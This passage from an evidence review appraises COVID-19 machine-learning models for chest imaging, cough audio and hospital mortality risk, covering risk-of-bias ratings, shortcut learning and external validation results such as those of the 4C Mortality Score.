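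Only one model, Carr's, was in both groups. It predicts intensive care or death within 14 days and had a C index of 0.79 in its developers' external test. A slightly different early version scored 0.78 at the UK centre. This shows no real drop, but a single comparison is weak evidence. The lowest scores at that centre came from models without a low-risk development study, including some built before the pandemic.

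### Chest imaging

Roberts and colleagues found 2,212 papers and preprints from 1 January to 3 October 2020. After they removed duplicates and checked titles and abstracts, 415 appeared to describe machine learning for diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting its course from chest images. After reading the full texts, they kept 319. Of these, 258 did not document their methods well enough for others to reproduce the results, so the team reviewed the remaining 61 in detail.

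Most of the excluded papers used deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. These papers had to meet eight requirements from a checklist for AI in medical imaging, and about half of those excluded failed at least three. Many didn't explain how they chose the final model, how they prepared the images (58%) or the details of the training (49%). Papers using older kinds of machine learning needed only 6 points out of 36 on a quality score, but 44 scored lower or did not name their data. Of these, 27 did not validate their models at all.

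Of the 61 papers that passed, 47 used only internal validation and 12 tested their models on truly external data. Roberts and colleagues rated 54 of the papers at high risk of bias in at least one domain and the other seven as unclear in at least one. They concluded that none of the models was of potential clinical use. The version published in Nature Machine Intelligence covered 62 papers, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Machine learning for Covid-19 diagnosis promising but still too flawed*.

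In this review, Roberts and colleagues appraised about one in seven of the 415 papers in detail, although people often retell it as a detailed appraisal of 415 tools that all turned out to be useless. The team states that excluding a paper for poor documentation was not a judgement on the quality of its algorithm. Some of the excluded papers had appeared in leading journals, including Radiology and Cell, and some omitted details that readers could have worked out from the published code, which the team deliberately ignored. A hospital would be right to refuse a program that only its developers could reproduce, and to ask for more information, but the missing information doesn't show that the program fails.

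### What a high-risk rating can tell us

PROBAST rates a study's risk of bias, so a high-risk rating does not directly measure how well the model works. In *Large-scale validation of the prediction model risk of bias assessment Tool*, Venema, Wessler and colleagues (2021) used published clinical prediction models to check whether the rating predicts performance in later tests. The median loss of discrimination, the ability to rank patients by risk, was 11.7% for high-risk models and 0.9% for low-risk ones. The rating therefore helps predict performance, but results for high-risk models varied widely. In a quarter of the comparisons they lost at least a third of their discrimination, and in another quarter they gained 2.6% or more.

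Wynants and colleagues rated two early Chinese models for predicting death in hospital at high risk of bias. Xie's model was marked down only for its analysis. Its C index fell from 0.98 in its developers' test to 0.76 at the UK centre, but no other model for predicting death scored higher there. The other model, a Wuhan rule that used three blood measurements, scored 0.58, with a 95% confidence interval that included 0.5, so it may have been no better than guessing. Its developers had used the last available blood results, which a doctor would not have when a patient arrives. The high-risk rating was a good reason to distrust both models' original figures, but it could not show which model was worth keeping.

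The ratings are also partly subjective. *Systematic metareview of prediction studies demonstrates stable trends in bias* examined 139 reviews that used PROBAST and found low agreement between raters. Some PROBAST questions also fit deep learning badly. The usual test of sample size compares the number of patients who have the outcome with the number of inputs, but a neural network reading an image has no short list of inputs to count. Roberts and colleagues instead used a rule of thumb that fewer than 500 COVID-19 images in the training data meant a high risk of bias, and they acknowledge that it is hard to tell in advance how many images are enough.

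Another fair objection is that studies were expected to assess calibration even though many imaging programs give only a yes or no. In the April 2020 update, eight imaging studies had a high-risk rating for analysis only because they had not assessed calibration. Dropping this requirement would have changed the overall rating of only one of them, because the other seven also had a high-risk rating in another domain.

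A more serious gap is that neither review could rate tools that no paper described. From July 2020, Wynants and colleagues added only peer-reviewed articles in English. They knew of models that doctors were using without any scientific publication, and of online risk calculators that developers launched before releasing the manuscript. The press reports of Alibaba's 96% accuracy cited no paper either. Commercial products may have been better than the published models, since some companies had thousands of scans, or they may have been worse, and these reviews can't show which.

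### Before the pandemic

A review by Andaur Navarro and colleagues helps test whether the rush of 2020 explains the poor ratings, because they applied PROBAST to machine-learning models published in 2018 and 2019 across all medical specialties. They found 152 eligible studies in a random tenth of nearly 25,000 articles, and rated 152 new models and 19 external validations. Nine of the 11 authors also worked on the living review, which makes it more likely that the two teams applied the checklist in the same way but also means that the reviews are not fully independent.

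| | Machine-learning models, 2018–2019 (171 ratings) | COVID-19 prognostic models, final version (606 ratings) |
|---|---|---|
| High risk overall | 87% | 90% |
| High risk for participants | 23% | 18% |
| High risk for predictors | 9% | 4% |
| High risk for analysis | 83% | 87% |
| Too few patients | 54% | 67% |
| Missing data handled badly | 40% | 48% |

The overall rates are almost the same, so urgency can't be the main reason most COVID-19 models were rated high-risk. The comparison is imperfect because Andaur Navarro and colleagues excluded models that used only logistic regression or similar methods, which were common in the COVID-19 papers. But non-emergency research has since produced similar results. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with acute on chronic liver failure* (2026) rated only 7 of 1,417 assessments at low risk. *Diagnostic Prediction Models for Primary Care*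 (2025) found no low-risk study among 15.

The typical COVID-19 model improved little with extra time. The median number of patients used to build a model was 338 in the July 2020 version of the review and 414 in the final version, although the later figure covers only prognostic models. Researchers on the best studies used the extra months to collect records on tens of thousands of hospital patients, or millions of people in the case of QCovid.

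The overall rating is too blunt to rule out some harm from haste, because when 87% of studies already fail, the rate can't rise much further even if each failing study gets worse. There are signs that failing studies did get worse. Among new models, 93% of those for COVID-19 were at high risk of bias in their analysis, against 84% before the pandemic. The difference is larger for overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training patients. Reviewers found that researchers had not dealt with it properly in 39% of the earlier models and 66% of the new COVID-19 models (250 of 381). The COVID-19 share falls to 41% if all 606 entries are counted, but the problem doesn't arise when researchers only test an existing model.

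Andaur Navarro and colleagues judged 97% of new diagnostic models from 2018 and 2019, before the pandemic, to be at high risk of bias. They excluded models that interpret images, but they cite an earlier review of deep learning for medical imaging in which 58 of 81 studies (72%) were at high risk. The figure in the Roberts review was 54 of 61 (89%), even though that team had already removed the worst-documented papers. Different reviewers made these judgements, so the gap may partly reflect different standards.

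The strongest sign of haste is how the imaging researchers chose their patients. Roberts and colleagues rated 45 of the 61 papers they assessed (74%) at high risk of bias in the selection of participants, often because the studies used public images of uncertain origin or controls of a very different age. The corresponding rates in the table, which come mostly from models that do not use images, are only 23% and 18%.

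## Experiments on what chest-scan and cough models had learned

Roberts and colleagues could not tell from the papers they reviewed what the models had learned. Other researchers ran experiments to find out, changing the images, the hospitals or the mix of patients and measuring how much the models' scores fell.

### X-rays with the lungs hidden

A model that diagnoses lung disease should fail when the lungs are hidden. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, took 144 X-rays from the public collection that supplied the COVID-19 cases for most early papers. They added images from three older collections, including the children's X-rays that several modellers had used as controls. They resized each image to 360 pixels on its shorter side, then blacked out a central 300-by-300-pixel square, which hid most of the lungs.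 They then used a neural network called AlexNet to identify which collection each image came from.

The network's AUC was 0.93 for distinguishing the COVID-19 collection from the NIH's X-rays and about 0.99 for distinguishing it from each of the other two. A study that took its cases from one collection and its controls from another could therefore have reported an excellent score even if its model ignored the lungs. The AUC slightly overstates the network's performance, since it assigned only 88 of the 144 COVID-19 images to the right collection. Maguolo and Nanni attribute the high scores mainly to how rarely it assigned other images to that collection.

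As a possible remedy, Maguolo and Nanni also tested the model on controls from a collection it had never seen. With the centres of the images again blacked out, they trained AlexNet on COVID-19 images and two of the older collections, then tested it on the third collection and the remaining COVID-19 images. A fair test should have given an AUC of about 0.5, since the lungs were hidden. The AUC was 0.68 with the NIH's images as the unseen controls, 0.62 with the second collection and 0.36 with the children's X-rays.

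The last score is worse than guessing because the children's X-rays looked so different from the other controls that the network classified them as COVID-19 more readily than it did the real cases. Testing on unseen controls therefore removes much of the false score, but the result still depends on which controls the researchers choose. Maguolo and Nanni recommend that any study using the COVID-19 collection also report how well a model can recognise the source of the images, so that readers can tell how much of the score depends on the lungs.

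This experiment shows that a shortcut was available, but not that any published model used it, because a network given images that include the lungs might use the lungs instead.

### Retrained models at new hospitals

Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington (2021) examined models that were given the whole image. Most developers had published instructions for building their models rather than the trained models, and training is random enough that the same instructions can produce different models. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team therefore built a network typical of dozens of studies and varied it slightly to produce hundreds of models to audit.

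They trained these models on data assembled as in the published papers, with COVID-19 cases from one source and controls from another. They then tested each model on held-out images from the same sources and on images from other hospitals. The models did very well on the first test, but their accuracy fell by half on the second, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021). The school's account does not specify which measure halved. If it was the AUC, a literal halving of a near-perfect score would leave the models no better than guessing.

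For *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues trained a network to tell COVID-19 from other pneumonia, which is harder than telling it from healthy lungs. They used only adult X-rays taken from the front or back, and cropped each image to the area around the lungs to remove letters and arrows in the corners.

| COVID-19 images | Pneumonia images | AUC on the same sources | AUC on new sources |
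|---|---|---|---|
| Hannover, Germany | US National Institutes of Health | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Valencia region, Spain | Valencia region, Spain | 0.96 | 0.63 |

Ben Ahmed and colleagues consider the perfect score in the first row suspicious in itself, because it is unlikely that anyone could distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonias perfectly by looking at the lungs.

Ben Ahmed and colleagues expected the Spanish data to solve the problem, because both sets of images came from the same regional health system and a single team had prepared them. The model did do better at new hospitals, and its score of 0.63 suggests that it may have learned some real signs of the disease, but it still lost most of its advantage over guessing. DeGrave's team found a similar drop in models trained on images from a single region. In Ben Ahmed's experiment, the likely reason is that the pneumonia images dated from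 before the pandemic, so the two groups still differed in when the hospitals had taken them, and perhaps in the equipment and staff.

A model may score lower at a new hospital because the patients there are harder to diagnose, so a lower score doesn't prove that it relied on shortcuts. Maguolo and Nanni describe a Spanish study whose model identified 97% of severe cases but only 66% of mild ones. Milder disease should only push the AUC down towards 0.5, not below it. An AUC of 0.38 is hard to explain unless the model had learned something about the sources that pointed to the wrong diagnosis in the new data.

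### Which features drove the answers

DeGrave's team looked for the shortcuts directly in three ways, beginning with saliency maps, which colour each part of an image according to how much it influenced the model's answer. Some maps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted text, arrows, the corners of the image or the diaphragm. These maps show which areas influenced the answer, but not which features within those areas mattered. A bright patch over the lungs could mean that the model responded to signs of pneumonia, or only to the contrast setting of a particular scanner.

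The team used generative adversarial networks to translate X-rays from uninfected patients into images that looked like those from the COVID-19 group, and the reverse. In this method, one network alters images while another learns to distinguish them from real ones, and training them against each other improves both. Comparing an image before and after translation shows which features separate the groups. When the researchers gave the altered images to the models they were auditing, most of the models' predictions switched, so the models must have been using at least some of the altered features. But a translation network would alter genuine signs of disease along with everything else that differs between the groups, so a switched prediction does not by itself show that a model is using a shortcut.

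The third experiment was simpler and more convincing. The researchers swapped only the written text between pairs of X-rays, one positive for COVID-19 and one negative. Physics World reports that the models' performance depended on this text. Text on an X-ray can't be a symptom, so the effect can't be explained by the models detecting disease.

Ben Ahmed's team had already cropped such text out of their images, and their model still failed at new hospitals. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that are each trained to detect one specific shortcut. It reports that image sharpness and contrast separated the positive from the negative X-rays in COVIDx, a collection assembled by computer scientists. These properties affect the whole picture, including the lungs, so neither cropping nor a saliency map would expose them. *Impact of Lung Segmentation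 on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a study by Bassi and Attux in which the maps looked reassuring because they highlighted the areas that radiologists considered important, yet the researchers still found that their model's results depended on the database.

### What better data could do

Janizek told Physics World that changing the design of the network made little difference, while collecting better data made a large one. The search for sharpness and contrast shortcuts supports this, since it found neither in three other collections that medical professionals had curated. One of those came from a single health system. (A collection without these two shortcuts may of course contain others.)

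The University of Washington team recommends that every hospital in a study supply both infected and uninfected patients. Janizek explained to the Allen School that no statistical correction can help if each hospital contributes only one group.

Models trained on more suitable data tend to score lower. Maguolo and Nanni cite a study by Castiglioni and colleagues, who collected their own X-rays of 250 infected and 250 healthy people for training and reported an AUC of 0.80 on a separate test set. That was much lower than most published scores, but Maguolo and Nanni thought the study avoided the problem they had found. Even a modest score can fall, as it did when *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* retested a model on a larger and more recent set of X-rays and its AUC dropped from 0.76 to 0.67. The researchers considered changes in vaccination,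 age and severity of disease as possible reasons, and concluded that the model may not generalise well.

A hospital could also adapt a model with its own images. Ben Ahmed and colleagues retrained their first model with 80 COVID-19 images and 80 pneumonia images from two collections it had not seen, and its accuracy on those collections improved. But the COVID-19 images again came from one collection and the pneumonia images from the other, so the model may only have learned a new shortcut. The team checked this with a type of saliency map, but the results were inconclusive.

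None of these experiments rules out a network that can diagnose COVID-19 from an X-ray. DeGrave's team tested typical models, not every published one, and a developer with unusually good data could reasonably say that the result does not apply to its model. Lee told the Allen School that she was still optimistic about AI for medical imaging, although preventing shortcuts would take more work.

### MIT's cough classifier

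Cough recordings seemed more promising than scans because anyone with a phone could make one at home. In the autumn of 2020, Laguarta, Hueto and Subirana reported in *COVID-19 Artificial Intelligence Diagnosis Using Only Cough Recordings* that their MIT model could detect 98.5% of infected people from a forced cough, with a specificity of 94.2% and an AUC of 0.97. Among people without symptoms, it detected every infection, with a specificity of 83.2%.

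The recordings came from volunteers who used a website in April and May 2020 and answered ten multiple-choice questions. The researchers took all 2,660 people who reported having COVID-19 and picked the same number of others at random. They trained the model on recordings from 4,256 of these 5,320 people and tested it on recordings from the remaining 1,064.

Volunteers reported their own diagnosis and said whether it came from an official test, a doctor or their own judgement. The headline figures cover only those in the test set who reported an official test. MIT News' *Artificial intelligence model detects asymptomatic Covid-19 infections through cellphone-recorded coughs* nevertheless described the roughly 2,500 positive recordings as coming from people with confirmed COVID-19. Laguarta and colleagues, by contrast, acknowledged that some labels based on a doctor's or a volunteer's assessment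 might be wrong, but argued that the model benefited from the additional training data.

The researchers proposed the model for daily screening of students, workers and the public, and wrote that pandemics could become "a thing of the past" if such tools were always running. Such screening depends most on the model's specificity for people without symptoms. If 2% of 1,000 such people are infected, the model would correctly flag all 20 of them and wrongly flag about 165 others, so only 11% of its positive results would be correct.

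To limit false alarms, the researchers suggested screening people in groups of 25, with an alert only when at least three test positive. They calculated that 1% of uninfected groups would trigger an alert, but this doesn't fit their own figures. If errors are independent, a specificity of 94.2% would produce three or more false positives in about 17% of uninfected groups. With the 83.2% specificity reported for people without symptoms, that rises to 82%. To reach 1%, the model would have to wrongly flag fewer than 2% of uninfected people, which would require a stricter cut-off that misses more infections.

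It is also unclear which features of a cough the model relied on. The researchers chose uninfected volunteers at random, without matching their symptoms to those of infected volunteers, so the model could score well by telling ill people from healthy people. Part of the model had first learned to tell English speakers from Spanish speakers by their coughs, with 86% accuracy. Laguarta and colleagues found this part the most useful for detecting COVID-19 and took this as a sign that it had learned about the lungs and airways. But if infected volunteers were more common in one language group, recognising the language would have helped too.

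IEEE Spectrum's *AI Recognizes COVID-19 in the Sound of a Cough* reports that the team's first models, built from scratch, stalled at about 70% accuracy. They made their breakthrough by reusing a system designed to detect Alzheimer's disease. Brian Subirana, one of the three researchers, found it "a bit counterintuitive" that people without symptoms were easier to classify, and suggested that other infections make symptomatic coughs harder to identify. The article also presents the success of several teams as a sign that infection always changes the voice. That inference is weak, because teams that recruit volunteers in similar ways can all find the same false signal.

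### The UK audio study

Between March 2021 and March 2022, researchers working on the UK government's pandemic response collected recordings from 67,842 people, of whom 23,514 had tested positive by PCR. The labels came from official test records, which avoided one weakness of the MIT data. Volunteers used a web page to report their symptoms and record a sentence about an afternoon cream tea, three sharp breaths out, a single cough and three coughs in a row.

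The team decided in advance which analyses to run and how to divide the volunteers into training and test sets. This guarded against trying many divisions and reporting the one with the most striking result. The test was not prospective, however, because the PCR results already existed.

The researchers trained three kinds of model: an older statistical method that used 6,373 measurements of each recording, a neural network designed to estimate its own uncertainty, and a transformer (a newer kind of neural network) already trained on more than two million other audio clips. The transformer did best, using the spoken sentence rather than the coughs. When the researchers divided the volunteers at random, as earlier studies had done, the transformer's AUC was 0.846 (95% confidence interval 0.838 to 0.854).

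That score would have been respectable for a cough app. The UK researchers had reviewed 93 earlier papers on detecting COVID-19 from audio, and 44 reported scores above 0.90. But they suspected that their own score depended on how people had joined the study.

### How recruitment creates a false link

The volunteers came from NHS Test and Trace, the national testing service, and from REACT, a survey that invited a random sample of people in England. Most people who used Test and Trace sought a test because they had symptoms, while most people invited to REACT were uninfected and had no symptoms. Infected volunteers therefore came mostly from a group in which symptoms were common, and many uninfected volunteers came from REACT and felt well.

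This can make a useless feature look informative. Suppose 10% of people are hoarse, whether or not they are infected, and hoarse people are nine times as likely to go for a test. Half of the infected people who come to the testing service will then be hoarse, because 10% × 9 equals 90% × 1. If the uninfected volunteers come from a random survey, only 10% of them will be hoarse. A model that detects only hoarseness would have an AUC of 0.70 in this study, even on held-out volunteers. In the general population its AUC would be 0.5, no better than chance.

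This is called recruitment bias. It can also exaggerate a real link, such as the one between COVID-19 and a cough. In the UK sample, the correlation between having symptoms and being infected was 0.66. The researchers estimated that it would be 0.15 in a general population with 2% infected. Part of the difference arises because a correlation also rises when infected people make up a larger share of the sample. The correlation would be about 0.45 with the study's share of infected people and the symptom rates assumed for the general population. The rest of the increase, from 0.45 to 0.66, comes from recruitment by symptoms.

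*Correspondence Is Not Transfer* (2026), which reuses the UK recordings, found that recruitment channel alone predicted infection almost perfectly in a training set of 20,714 people (AUC 0.997). The paper notes that this doesn't prove that audio models exploited the channel. Volunteers from both channels used the same web page, so a model would have had to infer the channel from how people sounded.

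### What was left after matching

The UK team dealt with recruitment bias by matching people into groups that shared the same recruitment channel, gender, ten-year age band and answers on six items, including cough, sore throat, asthma and shortness of breath. Within each group they kept equal numbers of infected and uninfected people and dropped the surplus at random. One group might contain women in their forties from Test and Trace who had a cough and a sore throat but no other symptoms. After matching, these facts no longer help to predict infection, so a model that detects only age, gender or the listed symptoms would score 0.5.

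The matched test set had 907 infected and 907 uninfected people.

| Training data | Test data | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random division | Random division | 0.846 |
| Standard, not matched | Matched | 0.619 |
| Standard, not matched | Matched, people who joined after 29 November 2021 | 0.621 |
| Matched | Matched | 0.635 |

Most of the original advantage over guessing was gone. Training on matched data hardly raised the score (last row). This counts against the possible objection that the model did poorly only because its biased training data had not required it to learn the sound of the infection itself. The matched training set was fairly small, though, with about 5,200 people.

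Even the remaining AUC of 0.62 may not be due entirely to the virus. In one exploratory analysis, the team replaced each infected person's recording with the most similar recording from an uninfected person. Every recording then came from someone without the virus, so sounds that only infection causes should not have helped a model separate the groups. The AUC of their simplest model fell from 0.60 to 0.55, still above the 0.50 expected by chance. This suggests that something the team had not measured, perhaps background noise or an unreported symptom, still differed between the groups. The researchers called these results inconclusive.

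### Audio against a questionnaire

The 0.619 obtained after matching measures how much a recording reveals beyond the person's age, gender and symptoms. It is not the accuracy that a cough app would have in use. COVID-19 causes coughs and sore throats, and an app could legitimately use them, but matching removes this information along with the bias.

To estimate the audio model's practical value, the team selected volunteers to resemble a general population. In the main version of this sample, 65% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people had symptoms, and the two groups had the same mix of ages and genders. The team compared the audio model with a simple model that used only questionnaire answers, such as symptoms, age and smoking.

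| Information used | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Audio only | 0.733 | 0.717–0.748 |
| Questionnaire only | 0.757 | 0.743–0.771 |
| Both | 0.787 | 0.772–0.801 |

A model based on a few questions, which needs no microphone or neural network, did slightly better than the best audio model. If anything, the comparison favored the audio model, because the questionnaire model's listed inputs did not include fever or loss of smell, and the team left the method at its default settings. The gap was wider on a dataset from another research group, whose questionnaire did cover those two symptoms. On that dataset, the questionnaire model scored 0.81, the UK team's audio model 0.68 and the other group's own audio model 0.66.

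Combining the recordings with the questionnaire raised the AUC from 0.757 to 0.787. Out of every 100 pairs of one infected and one uninfected person, the combined model would rank three more pairs correctly. The gain is too consistent to be chance, so the recordings contained some information missing from the questionnaire. That information could be a sound caused by the virus, the severity of a cough that the form recorded only as yes or no, or an unmeasured difference between the groups.

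A small gain in AUC also might not improve decisions. The team calculated how many infections each model would prevent, minus the harm of isolating people unnecessarily, for different levels of prevalence and rates of spread. Adding audio to the questionnaire helped only under some of these conditions. An audio test might still be useful where a questionnaire is not, for instance if people have a reason to lie about their symptoms.

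### Whether a better cough model could work

The UK study can't rule out that a better model would work. It did not test MIT's classifier, and its recordings came from a later period than MIT's, with different variants and many vaccinated people. Matching needs large numbers of volunteers and can only balance what researchers have measured. The UK researchers thought more sophisticated audio methods were worth pursuing. But three quite different models had failed to find a strong signal in far more recordings than MIT had, so a better network alone seems unlikely to be enough.

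MIT's team had partly anticipated the problem with symptoms. Subirana stressed to MIT News that the model's strength was in finding infections without symptoms, and that it was not meant to tell COVID-19 from flu or asthma in people already ill. The UK results give little support to that defence, because the matched groups included people without symptoms and the scores were consistent with an AUC of about 0.62 across all the groups. Laguarta and colleagues had also said that hospital trials were under way to check whether the model would be as accurate in use, which was the right next step for a claim based on volunteers from a website.

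An Australian company, ResApp Health, took that step with its cough test while the drug company Pfizer was trying to buy ResApp. The test had detected nine out of ten infections in a pilot study. Sami (2022), in *Pfizer revises Resapp offer on heels of failed data confirmation study*, reports that in a later independent study it fell short of the sensitivity and specificity Pfizer required. According to the Albany Advertiser's *ResApp Health says more work needed on COVID-19 cough test algorithm*, sensitivity was 84% and specificity 58%, so the test wrongly flagged 42 of every 100 uninfected people. Pfizer cut its offer from 20.7 to 14.6 Australian cents a share. ResApp said it was still confident that COVID-19 has a unique sound, but accepted that its algorithm needed more research before it could be sold.

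## Risk scores tested on new patients

Scores that estimate a hospital patient's risk of dying are easier to re-test than models that analyze scans or coughs. Most of them use data hospitals already record, and many are simple formulas that another team can apply without the developers' help, so independent researchers could check dozens of them on new patients.

### Three blood measurements

In May 2020 Yan, Zhang and colleagues published *An interpretable mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients* in Nature Machine Intelligence. They applied a machine-learning method to the records of patients in Wuhan and reduced the result to a decision tree with three steps:

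1. Predict death if LDH, an enzyme that leaks from damaged cells, is above 365 units per litre.
2. Otherwise, predict survival if C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, is below 41.2 mg per litre.
3. Otherwise, predict survival if lymphocytes make up more than 14.7% of white blood cells, and death if they do not.

The team reported that the rule was more than 90% accurate about ten days in advance. In Asian Scientist's *These Three Biomarkers May Predict COVID-19 Death Risk*, they say it could "help to quickly prioritize patients" in crowded hospitals.

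The test group had 110 patients and only 13 died, so a single extra missed death would lower the rule's sensitivity by almost eight percentage points. The ten days are also less useful than they sound, because the team counted back from each patient's death or discharge, and a doctor at the bedside doesn't know how many days remain. Ferreira (2022), in *Time-to-event assessment for the discovery of the proper prognostic value*, questions whether a plain choice between "dead" and "alive" suits a problem about time.

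Three groups published re-tests of the rule in the same journal: Quanjel and colleagues in the Netherlands, Dupuis and colleagues in French intensive care units, and Barish and colleagues in New York. Chatterjee, Wilmink and colleagues later compared the rule with age alone on the Dutch, French and original Wuhan data (*Improving and Externally Validating Mortality Prediction Models for COVID-19*, 2022). Gupta, Marks and colleagues tested it in London (*Systematic evaluation and external validation of 22 prognostic models among hospitalised adults*, 2020), and Galanter, Rodríguez-Fernández and colleagues tested it in Chicago (*Predicting clinical outcomes among hospitalized COVID-19 patients*, 2021).

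| Patients | AUC of the rule | AUC of age alone |
|---|---|---|
| Wuhan, 344 from the original data | 0.868 | 0.833 |
| Netherlands, 305 | 0.633 | 0.775 |
| France, 116 in intensive care | 0.552 | 0.645 |
| London, 411 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Chicago, 145 | 0.69 | not reported |

The comparison slightly disadvantages the rule, which sorts patients into a few groups at most, while age ranks nearly everyone separately. The differences in Wuhan and France are also small enough to be due to chance. But even on the data used to develop the rule, the three blood measurements had no clear advantage over age. The New York result seems to have been just as poor. AONL's *COVID-19 severity prediction tools limited by inadequate datasets*, a summary of a STAT News article, reports that a model used successfully in Wuhan was "no better than a roll of the dice" in New York.

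### Why the rule failed elsewhere

Galanter and colleagues trace the failure in Chicago to the first step. LDH averaged 274 in the Wuhan patients and 386 in Chicago, so the rule predicted death for many people who survived. More than a quarter of the Chicago patients with a measurement were above 365, but only about 10% of the test group died. Chatterjee and colleagues report a median LDH of 389 among French survivors, so the rule must have predicted death for more than half of them at the first step. In Wuhan, three-quarters of survivors had an LDH of about 312 or less.

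Nobody knows why LDH was higher in Chicago. Galanter and colleagues doubt that ethnicity explains it, because a study of healthy people in Hawaii found at most minor differences between groups. They suggest that patients may have come to hospital at a different stage of the infection.

Another model from Wuhan, which combined LDH with age and C-reactive protein, had an AUC of 0.89 in Chicago. It used logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements, so a patient with an LDH of 370 gets nearly the same predicted risk as one with 360. Under Yan's rule, that difference can reverse the prediction. Models that avoid such jumps can still perform poorly on new patients. *Prognostic value of serum/plasma neurofilament light chain for COVID‐19‐associated mortality* describes a model that combined Yan's three measurements with age and sex. Its AUC was 0.91 in the patients used to build it and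 0.60 in one of the later groups.

Yan's team published a reply to *External validation demonstrates limited clinical utility of the interpretable mortality prediction model* (2021), the comment from New York. The team had derived its rule from each patient's last blood sample, so the rule might still work as a warning during a hospital stay, though not for prioritising new arrivals. The London and Chicago researchers tested it on samples taken around admission, when signs of approaching death may not yet have appeared.

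Three of the eight models from China that Galanter and colleagues tested in Chicago had AUCs between 0.84 and 0.89, although the researchers had expected the models to fail there. The hospital built its own model for predicting death on its first 309 patients. The model's AUC fell from 0.98 on those patients to 0.84 on the next group. Only 21 patients in that group died, so none of these figures is precise. In practice, the models also gave no prediction for 27% of patients on average, because doctors hadn't ordered all the necessary blood tests.

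### Twenty-two models against age and oxygen

The living review's 22 entries from a single UK centre come from a study by Gupta and colleagues. Seventeen of the models were made for COVID-19 and five were older. Gupta and colleagues rebuilt each model from its published description and applied it to adults admitted to University College Hospital between February and April 2020. Of the 411 patients, 115 died and 180 deteriorated, meaning they died or needed more breathing support than ordinary oxygen.

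The models' AUCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.78. Age alone scored 0.76 for predicting death in hospital, and blood oxygen on arrival scored 0.76 for predicting deterioration. NEWS2, a warning score that British hospitals already used, was one of the two models that reached 0.78, although it had the easier task of predicting only 24 hours ahead. Hospitals elsewhere also relied on general warning tools, such as the Epic Deterioration Index. More than 100 hospitals were using that index, according to MedCity News' *In scramble to respond to Covid-19, hospitals turned to models*.

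Gupta and colleagues also calculated net benefit, which weighs correct alerts against unnecessary ones. Suppose doctors want to closely monitor anyone whose risk of death is at least 20%. The odds at that threshold are 20 to 80, or one to four, so each unnecessary alert subtracts a quarter of what a correct one adds. If 280 of 1,000 patients will die, a score that flags 240 of them, along with 300 survivors, has a net benefit of (240 − 300/4)/1,000, or 0.165. Monitoring everyone gives (280 − 720/4)/1,000, or 0.10. The score is therefore worth using, unless a simpler method does as well.

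In London, no model had a consistently higher net benefit than age or oxygen level alone across thresholds from 0 to 50%. Gupta and colleagues first adjusted every model to the local death rate, so poor calibration doesn't explain the result. They picked the best of five single measurements on the same patients they used for the comparison, which gives age and oxygen level a slight advantage, but both were obvious candidates beforehand. The larger limitation is that the patients all came from one hospital in one wave. The study also left out models that needed a CT scan.

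### The same scores in 18 countries

de Jong, Rousset and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19*, pooled records of 46,914 hospital patients from 18 countries, about 60% of them from Mexico. They tested eight models that had avoided the worst flaws in choosing patients. The table shows the four that ranked patients best. Its last column gives the range in which the result for a new hospital or country would probably fall.

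| Model | C index in developers' own test | Pooled C index | Actual deaths per 100 predicted | Likely range at a new site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4C Mortality Score (UK) | 0.77 | 0.80 | 71 | 21 to 239 |
| Wang's clinical model (China) | 0.83 | 0.77 | 65 | 23 to 189 |
| Xie's model (China) | 0.98 | 0.75 | 96 | 21 to 428 |
| Hu's model (China) | 0.88 | 0.74 | 61 | 15 to 248 |

All three Chinese models performed worse on new patients than in their original tests, and the one with the highest original score dropped the most. Wang's clinical model uses only age and a history of high blood pressure or heart disease. The same team's laboratory model uses eight inputs, mostly blood measurements, and had the lowest C index of all eight models after de Jong and colleagues allowed for differences between countries.

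The last two columns matter to a doctor who uses a fixed threshold. Suppose a hospital sends patients to a high-dependency ward if the 4C calculator gives a risk of 10% or more. The true risk at that threshold would be about 7% on average, but at a new site it could plausibly be as low as 2% or as high as 24%. The same policy could therefore fill the ward with people in little danger or leave out people in serious danger.

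Xie's model came closest on average, with 96 deaths for every 100 predicted, because large errors in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. Its predictions were also too extreme. The calibration slope, which measures this, is 1 for a well-calibrated model and was 0.45 for Xie's. If the model was right about patients with a 20% risk, a patient given a 2% risk would have had a true risk of about 7%, and one given 80% would have had about 47%.

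None of the eight models was well calibrated in every country. De Jong and colleagues conclude that hospitals should adjust even the best ones with local data before using them. They add that a doctor can't tell from a high risk of death who would benefit from intensive care, because some patients will die with or without it.

### The 4C Mortality Score

The score that did best came from a study planned before COVID-19 existed. In 2012, an international group had written a standard protocol for studying new infections. A British version already had approval when researchers activated it on 17 January 2020, so hospitals could start collecting the same facts about each patient in the same way. When the team built the score, it had records of more than 35,000 patients from 260 hospitals. The team used lasso regression, which drops inputs that add little, and rounded the remaining weights to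 whole points.

| Measurement | Points |
|---|---|
| Age | 50–59: 2; 60–69: 4; 70–79: 6; 80 or over: 7 |
| Sex | Male: 1 |
| Other long-term illnesses | One: 1; two or more: 2 |
| Breaths per minute | 20–29: 1; 30 or more: 2 |
| Blood oxygen without extra oxygen | Below 92%: 2 |
| Consciousness | Less than fully alert: 2 |
| Urea in the blood (mmol per litre) | 7–14: 1; above 14: 3 |
| C-reactive protein (mg per litre) | 50–99: 1; 100 or more: 2 |

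A 72-year-old man scores 14 out of 21 if he is fully alert, has diabetes, takes 24 breaths a minute, and has an oxygen saturation of 90%, a urea of 8 and a C-reactive protein of 120. The score also uses cut-offs, but a measurement just over one of them usually changes the total by only a point or two, whereas the first cut-off in Yan's model could decide the whole prediction.

The developers then tested the finished score prospectively on 76,588 patients admitted to 306 British hospitals between August 2020 and February 2021 (Knight, Gupta and colleagues, 2021, *Prospective validation of the 4C prognostic models for adults hospitalised with COVID-19*). The C index was 0.78 overall and between 0.77 and 0.81 in each region.

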